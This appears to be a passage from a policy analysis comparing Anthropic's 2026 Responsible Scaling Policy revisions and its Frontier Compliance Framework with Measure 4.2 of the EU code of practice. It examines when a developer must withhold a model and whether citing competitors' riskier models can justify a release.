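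Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations involving "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, but Anthropic has not yet matched them.

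In an April 2026 revision, Anthropic clarified that it might also consider pausing in other situations. The July 2026 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), states that the company "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer, which is still much weaker than a promise to pause.

### A separate document for legal obligations

Anthropic published a separate compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, before California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Anthropic, the framework serves "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. In February 2026, the company named the EU's codes of practice among the requirements it addresses through "public documentation including its Frontier Compliance Framework".

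The voluntary policy could not serve as a complete Framework under the Code. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks or refers to cyber operations, all of which fall within the four risks that every signatory must assess. The compliance document covers them, along with sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic's announcement does not list harmful manipulation, which signatories must also assess. The company may address it in another document, since the word "including" in the announcement implies that there is more than one.

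For Measure 4.2, the most important question is whether Anthropic's compliance document contains a firmer stopping rule than its voluntary policy. Anthropic's announcement describes a tiered system for evaluating models and an approach to mitigations, but not when the company would refuse to release a model. The question has mattered more since February 2026, because readers can no longer assume that Anthropic's voluntary pledge and its commitment under the Code are consistent.

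### Whether the new policy conflicts with Measure 4.2

Critics of the change have focused on trust and safety. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments and barriers to releasing models", though he welcomed its honesty about this. Williams and Freund thought that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They mention the Code in their footnotes but do not raise a breach of Measure 4.2 as a concern.

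What Anthropic has promised in its policy is nevertheless arguably in tension with what it accepted as a signatory. The table compares the two.

| Situation | Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Measure 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model but no strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Delay as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead | Do not proceed unless the risks are found acceptable |
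| All competitors with highly capable models have strong safeguards, and Anthropic's are weaker | Delay until Anthropic matches them | The same rule |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards, and Anthropic cannot reduce its own model's risk to an acceptable level | No promise to delay, but Anthropic would strongly consider a pause | The same rule |

The conflict can arise in the last situation. Suppose Anthropic has a model with inadequate safeguards against biological misuse, and a competitor is about to release a similar model with even weaker ones. Under its voluntary policy, Anthropic could argue that its own release would add little to the danger, which it calls a marginal risk analysis. If this argument played a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, would have to approve the Risk Report. Anthropic would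 also have to explain in the report whether the risks were "justified by corresponding benefits". The policy would then allow the release.

Under Measure 4.2, Anthropic could not place that model on the EU market and would have to keep working on the safeguards, whatever the competitor planned. Launching it only in the United States might not be enough, because the Measure also covers further development and the company's own use.

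Anthropic did not break the Code simply by adopting the new policy. The policy allows the company to proceed in such a case but does not require it to, so Anthropic can comply with both texts by following the stricter one. It also wrote in version 3.0 that it would deal separately with legal requirements that "exceed or differ from" the policy. Anthropic would breach the Code only if it actually decided to go ahead with a model whose risks it had not found acceptable under its Framework.

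Anthropic could also try to remove the conflict by changing its acceptance criteria. It might define a biological risk as acceptable if other available models already create the same risk. The Code does not expressly forbid this, but Anthropic would struggle to justify it, because a competitor's careless release does not make either model safe. If every signatory used such a criterion, each could cite the others' models to justify releasing its own, and none would ever have to withhold a model because of that risk.

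Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge is also an argument for rules like Measure 4.2, because a company that fears losing ground by pausing alone should find it easier to pause if its competitors are under the same duty. Anthropic concludes that outside bodies should probably decide which developers need to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Williams and Freund reply that, by its own logic, the company should campaign harder for regulation. The Code only partly meets the need for regulation. It applies the same rule to every signatory, but each sets its own criteria, and some major developers have not signed.

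The new Risk Reports could make Measure 4.2 easier to enforce against Anthropic. Anthropic promises to acknowledge in them when it thinks a model poses "significant risks in absolute terms", even if the model adds little to the danger from other companies' systems, and to assess the risk that remains after its safeguards. The AI Office can compare these public statements with the Model Report, in which the company explains why the same model's risks are acceptable. The two documents could be consistent, since a significant risk can still be acceptable. But if Anthropic cited competitors' behaviour to justify a release in a Risk Report and left this out of the Model Report, the Office would have good reason to ask which explanation was the actual basis for the release.
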